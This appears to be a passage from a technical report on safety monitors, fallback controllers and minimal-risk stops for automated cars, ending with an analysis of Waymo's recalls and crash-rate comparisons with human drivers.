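ARGUS more than doubled the success rates, although the cars still failed on most routes. None of the three networks completed any of the 20 longer routes, with or without ARGUS. ARGUS took over in 94% of the cases where a takeover was necessary, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary. In a smaller test on ten routes, switching after a single warning caught every hazard, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. Switching only after eight warnings out of ten missed half of the hazards.

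Computing time would be a problem on a real road, although the simulator could wait for the calculations. The monitor took 0.37 seconds per check, almost all of it spent working out the scene from camera images, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 11 metres in that time. UniAD needed 0.53 seconds for each plan, so four consecutive plans would take about two seconds. Choosing the fallback action took about 0.012 seconds.

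The fallback controller would also need new settings. It uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle. At the target speed, the formula brakes at a × (s\*/s)², where s is the gap to the obstacle and

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here Δv is the closing speed, s₀ a minimum gap, T a time margin, a the maximum acceleration and b the normal braking rate. Wang and colleagues set b to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. With their settings, a car travelling at its target speed of 30 metres per second would brake at only 2.7 metres per second squared when it was 84 metres from a stationary obstacle. It would need to brake at 5.4 to stop in time, so the formula delays hard braking until a real car may no longer be able to brake hard enough. This matters much less in the paper's examples, where the cars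 were moving at about 5 metres per second.

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal safety guarantee, but it assumes that perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate. Their design does not cover sensor faults or delays in the controls.

### Recovering after the switch

A fallback controller that only brakes can prevent a collision but leave the car stranded. *AutoAgent0*, released in October 2026, shows this trade-off. The system checks each planned path, corrects the list of detected objects and, if it rejects every path, uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing on one side. *AutoAgent0* reports results on the *Fail2Drive* routes as the designers added these parts to a driving network called SparseDriveV2.

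| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With path checks | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With path checks and corrected objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The path checks prevented most of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car could only brake. Adding recovery manoeuvres let the car complete many more routes but almost tripled the remaining collisions. Braking alone is the better choice for avoiding collisions, but a robotaxi company also has to consider the danger and disruption that stranded cars cause.

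Choosing manoeuvres at random gave a success rate of 73.0%, slightly worse than braking, so choosing well matters as much as having the manoeuvres available. With exact data about the scene instead of its own detections, the system succeeded on 90.3% of routes, which shows that perception errors still limited it.

Two other monitors lowered the success rate. On a subset of 160 routes, SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.8%. That fell to 55.6% with braking based on the RSS safe-distance rules, and to 46.3% with a monitor that slowed the car whenever the network seemed uncertain. Both slightly raised the driving score, which also gives credit for partly completed routes.

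The recovery step is slow. Claude Opus 5, the language model in the main tests, typically took 4.7 seconds to answer a request, and a car at 30 metres per second would travel 141 metres in that time. The faster path check therefore has to prevent the immediate collision, and the language model can then help a car that is stationary or moving slowly.

A safe action can still make the trip impossible to finish. Tsai and Hariri simulated faulty commands that made a car skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. A conventional Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, because no collision was imminent. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. The simulator was simple and used no camera images, but real robotaxis face a similar problem when a collision-free route leads into a closed street.

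### Asking a remote assistant

A remote assistant looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car still does the driving. No assistant could help in time with the obstacle 2.8 seconds away. Remote assistance suits a car that has already slowed or stopped and needs a judgement, such as whether a police officer is waving it through. It is less useful when the sensors have failed, because the assistant sees the same blurred image.

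It also depends on cars needing help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections, and Waymo suspended service that evening. Tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

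Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait five minutes for an answer. Hiring twice as many assistants would prevent this backlog, but they would have little to do on ordinary days and could not help a car that had lost its connection.

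Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is hard to organise if assistants deal with each car separately.

During the power cut, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in groups. The company then planned a software update to let them cross dark signals "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reports. The update in effect raises the alarm threshold, so cars should send fewer requests but will make more of these crossings without a human check.

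### Stopping

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. From 30 metres per second, a comfortable stop at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer and requires the car to detect the lane lines and any vehicles beside it. Stopping in the lane requires much less perception but can be far more dangerous.

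Two crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car on a motorway can be. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes Electrek's reporting on the crashes, which killed the drivers of two 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars. One car stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of 6 October, and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. The other stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

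Tesla reported to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged in both cars and that their speed was zero. It withheld the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information, so the public can't tell whether the cars stopped because of a false detection, a fault, a driver who had stopped responding or something else. The crashes show that stopping in a live lane is dangerous, but they are not evidence that a monitor caused either car to stop.

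Moving out of the lane can be worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The car had correctly detected a collision, so a better collision alarm would not have helped. It should have located the pedestrian before moving, or stayed still if it could not. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

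A stopped car should stay where it is if a person is underneath it, but it often needs to move if it is in the middle of a motorway, so no fixed rule handles both situations. To choose, the car needs reliable data about its surroundings, and a perception alarm means that data may be wrong. Engineers can reduce this problem by using separate sensors for the stopping manoeuvre, and by making the car stay still after any collision with a person whose position is unknown.

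### What the UN rules require

New UN rules cover cars that drive themselves, with or without a person ready to take over, but not systems that a driver must constantly supervise, such as the ones in the two Teslas. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

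The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to write into its own law.

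The global version requires that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, as the law firm Sidley quotes it. Missing a pedestrian would therefore breach the requirement even if no component was broken. The rules don't require a particular technology, such as a separate monitor. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, so they must justify their own limits on missed failures and false alarms.

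A system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of UN rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

The rules are less specific about where the car should stop. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they set out when a car must reach this stopped condition but not how. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe place that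 complies with traffic rules.

The reporting rules have a related gap. Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach the stopped state when required. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on those reports, notes that they need not report a stop merely because the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A regulator who counted only reported failures could therefore miss a pattern of dangerous stops that had not yet caused a serious crash.

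The draft global rules also addressed the situation in the Cruise case. After a collision, the car should stay where it is "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that this seems to assume help will arrive quickly, but emergency response times vary widely across the United States. The car could be hit again while waiting for instructions on a remote motorway, although it could repeat the Cruise accident if it moved without them.

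China has set a firmer timetable with its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person in a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

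## Comparing the case for monitoring with what happens on the road

Waymo's recall reports show how driverless cars fail in ordinary service. In several of these failures, the car had already detected the hazard. A manufacturer must file such a report with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update has already fixed the defect in every car. The recall count includes every vehicle that had the faulty software, whether or not it malfunctioned.

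### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and must stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, this happened as follows:

1. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
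2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

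The priority features had not caused this behaviour before the August release. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events, and all affected cars had an update by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it considered the repair sufficient.

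The violations continued, in at least one case for a different reason. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

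The car had in effect raised an alarm and made a safe first response, but a human error then cancelled it. Software could guard against this by combining the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

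That is still too high for driving past a bus that children may be boarding, so the car should wait or ask a second assistant.

### The query into the school-bus repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall repair worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

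This shows that the violations continued, but not that the repair had no effect. The fault was active for about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year, most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three quarters. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about NHTSA's filing, the total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much the rate changed.

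*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited. Waymo's first known incident, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing on the incident, warns that driving into such water can cause a loss of control. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the software detected the water, so it is unclear whether the car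 could have stopped in time.

Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The temporary measure narrows the operational design domain. It works even if the car can't judge the depth of the water, but it takes cars off some roads that turn out to be dry. It also depends on predicting where it will flood, so a car could still drive into water from a burst main on a sunny day.

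### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it in July, attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

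The two causes need different monitors. If the network missed the cones, a check for lidar points outside all of its bounding boxes might have found them. If the network detected the cones but the driving policy prioritized something else, the monitor would have to check the planned path.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This slowing is similar to the mild, early response to an alarm described in the previous section. Waymo also improved its data on planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that enters one.

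Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software four days later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway service at the end of July.

### California's freeway ban and two more recalls

The problem returned in the autumn. In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police cars weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them.

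California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents behind the ban followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

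On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of the month, so it kept its driverless cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

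### Would an anomaly monitor have helped?

The table is one interpretation of the filings and news reports. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA sorts the cases this way, and Waymo left the "cause" field blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones.

| Case | Did the car detect the hazard? | What went wrong | Was the situation new? | Would an anomaly monitor have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
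| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | The policy put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped | No | Unlikely |
| School bus, January 2026 | Partly; the car asked for help | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | No | Unlikely; the car had already stopped |
| Flooded lane | Yes | The policy slowed the car instead of stopping it | Uncommon but foreseeable | Little; the software had already detected the water |
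| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Apparently not | The car did not recognise the closure signs | No | Possibly |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Unclear | The software missed the zone, gave it too little priority, or both | No | Possibly |
| Police traffic break | Unclear | The car tried to pass | Yes, or nearly | Perhaps |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, at first | The car lost sight of the officer | Uncommon | Possibly |

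An anomaly monitor would probably have missed the school-bus failures of autumn 2025, because the software had changed but the images were ordinary. A monitor of the network's internal activations might have detected a difference, but engineers normally recalibrate such a monitor for each release, so it would have classified the new activations as normal.

A simple rule against moving off while a school bus ahead has its stop arm out would have suited this failure better. Waymo's onboard safety layer, described earlier, is supposed to check each planned path against traffic laws. Waymo published its description of the layer in 2026, and the recall report does not mention the layer. The public therefore can't tell whether it was in use in autumn 2025 or, if it was, whether it lacked a rule for school buses or relied on the same faulty predictions.

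Such a rule can be strict because a false alarm does little harm. A car that waits needlessly behind a bus may lose half a minute. A monitor for freeway construction zones would need a milder first response, such as slowing down or moving away from the cones.

In both the flooded lane case and the 2018 Uber crash, the car detected the hazard but did not brake as it should have. Another alarm about the water would have added little unless it also forced a stop.

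In the Phoenix cases, checking the car's route against other data looks more promising than searching for unusual images. Closure signs and cones are common, so an anomaly monitor may not flag them, but an up-to-date list of planned closures would show that the route led into one.

The traffic break is the best case for an anomaly monitor. Police cars rarely weave across several lanes with their lights on, and a monitor that tracked other vehicles could flag the unusual movement without identifying it as a traffic break. Slowing down and staying behind the police would have been a safe response. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break and responding that way.

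A monitor that checks consistency over time might have helped with the police officer. If a tracked officer disappears behind a lorry, the car can keep following the last instruction until there is evidence that it no longer applies. It isn't clear from the available accounts whether Waymo's software kept track of the officer, or what the car was doing when the collision happened.

A separate investigation followed a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A monitor can't detect a child who is completely hidden, but it could recognise that parked vehicles were hiding a large area near a school at drop-off time. The car could then slow down before anyone appeared. NHTSA has not determined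 whether the Waymo should have driven differently.

### Repairing known failures one at a time

Hogan expects companies to solve unexpected situations as they come up, "recall by recall". This approach has an advantage over the way human drivers learn, because many cars can be corrected after only a few have made a mistake. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars within 12 days of first releasing the school-bus fix.

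Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. The same release put the school-bus fault into the whole driverless fleet, and seven cars entered coned-off lanes in the Bay Area on one day. If several of them used the same gap in the cones, an alert about the first could have kept the others out. Waymo's operations centre could send such an alert without knowing why the first car had failed.

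Fixing one cause can leave others in place. The November 2025 update stopped cars from setting off to clear the way for a bus, but the car in Austin set off because a person had given it a wrong answer. A check on the action itself could cover both causes by stopping the car from passing an extended stop arm for any reason. The check would still have to detect the arm, and the car in Austin was uncertain enough to ask for help.

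The freeway fix may also have been too narrow. The July report describes a better response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, so the improvement may not have applied there.

Engineers also need a lot of evidence to show that a repair has worked. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses, without a violation, to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the fleet met 500 such buses a day, this would take 60 school days. Simulation can shorten the wait, but it would not have exposed the Austin failure unless the engineers had also simulated wrong answers from assistants.

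A general monitor offers some protection against causes of failure that nobody has found yet. These cases suggest that it should check what the car is about to do, as well as whether the scene looks unusual. The stopgap repairs for flooding and freeways take a third approach, keeping the car away from a whole type of situation until engineers understand the problem. This is the most dependable option, but the company loses part of its service.

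### Waymo's account

Waymo describes the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and says that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or from the school-bus behaviour covered by the 2025 recall. Before that recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The five human drivers in Austin show that this comparison is fair, but a company can correct its whole fleet at once, so regulators may reasonably expect it to do better than a careless driver.

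The absence of collisions is good evidence that the cars kept avoiding people and vehicles while breaking the rules, but weaker evidence that the behaviour was safe. Even if one illegal pass in 1,000 led to a collision, 12 cited passes would most likely involve no collisions.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Waymo's main argument is its overall crash record. The company compares the crashes in its driverless miles with those average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Its crash data comes from reports it must file with NHTSA. The latest comparison runs to the end of June 2026 and covers 271 million miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

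Waymo reports the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The other two columns follow from those figures and are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
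| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes. If crashes happen independently, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement. The other two rows include many more crashes, so chance affects them less.

An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries. Missed pedestrians are a main reason for monitoring object detection, and the reduction in pedestrian injuries suggests that Waymo's cars rarely miss a pedestrian for long enough to hit them.

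### Independent checks on the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four cities and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety*.

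Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles implies only about 64 Waymo crashes in the whole study, so the Austin result is probably based on very few crashes.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The analysis found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also reflect who was responsible for the crash, whereas Waymo's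 own comparison does not account for fault.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by 96% and all crashes fall by 80%, intersection crashes drop to a fifth of their former share. The paper's results agree with the mileage studies on intersections, but the method can't measure an overall crash rate, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

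### Criticisms of the crash comparisons

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and that the most serious crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas partly answers the first objection, but it doesn't show how a Waymo would drive elsewhere. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways, where the construction incidents happened.

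Empty cars make the injury figures look better. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Suppose two cars with one occupant each collide, and each person has a 10% chance of injury. The chance that at least one is injured is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one car is empty, the chance falls to 10%. A fleet that was empty half the time would therefore have about 24% fewer injury crashes of this kind without driving any better.

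This effect is too small to explain an 82% reduction. It also matters less for airbag deployments, which can happen in an empty car or in the other vehicle. The reduction in Waymo's airbag deployments is also 82%. Whether the car is empty makes no difference to injuries among pedestrians and cyclists.

Counting crashes without miles would mislead in the other direction. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. The miles also have to match the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles but warns that the miles come only from California, while the incidents come from several places and include near misses.

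The good crash record is consistent with the repeated recalls. None of the 24 freeway incidents in the two construction and closed-lane recalls appears to have caused a crash, so they don't raise the crash rate. A crash comparison measures harm that has already happened, but violations near children or road workers can reveal a risk before anyone is hurt.

### What public records leave out

Neither the recalls nor the crash comparisons show how well any monitor works. Waymo left the field for "any warning that can occur" blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones. A company could describe an alarm there, though the field may seem irrelevant to a car without a driver. Because it is blank, the public doesn't know whether a monitor was active or whether it raised an alarm.

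Successful alarms are also missing from the record, because a company has no crash or violation to report when a monitor prevents one. The table shows two imaginary fleets that would look the same to an outside observer.

| | Fleet with a good monitor | Fleet with a poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1,000 | 20 |
| Failures the monitor caught | 990 | 10 |
| Failures that became public | 10 | 10 |
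| Recall | 99% | 50% |

The first fleet has the better monitor but a much worse driving system. Its safety depends almost entirely on the monitor, so a drop in recall from 99% to 97% would triple the number of public failures. Regulators would need to know this before approving an update to the monitor.

Recall reports also give no failure rate. Waymo's report doesn't give the number of times its cars encountered school buses, so the 12 citations could come from 500 encounters or from 50,000. The count also depends on who was watching. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. The Robot Report reports that five of them came after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem. A district without cameras might have recorded none. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped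 school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation, cites media reports as the reason for it.

False alarms are almost as hard to see. Passengers may notice a needless stop, and residents notice when many cars stop at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. But a slight slowdown looks like cautious driving, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a monitor caused it.

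To judge a monitor, regulators would need the number of alarms per million miles, the share that were correct, and the number of failures that raised no alarm. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar counts from its low-visibility monitor. A company would also have to estimate what would have happened without each alarm, for example by using the paired simulator runs described earlier.
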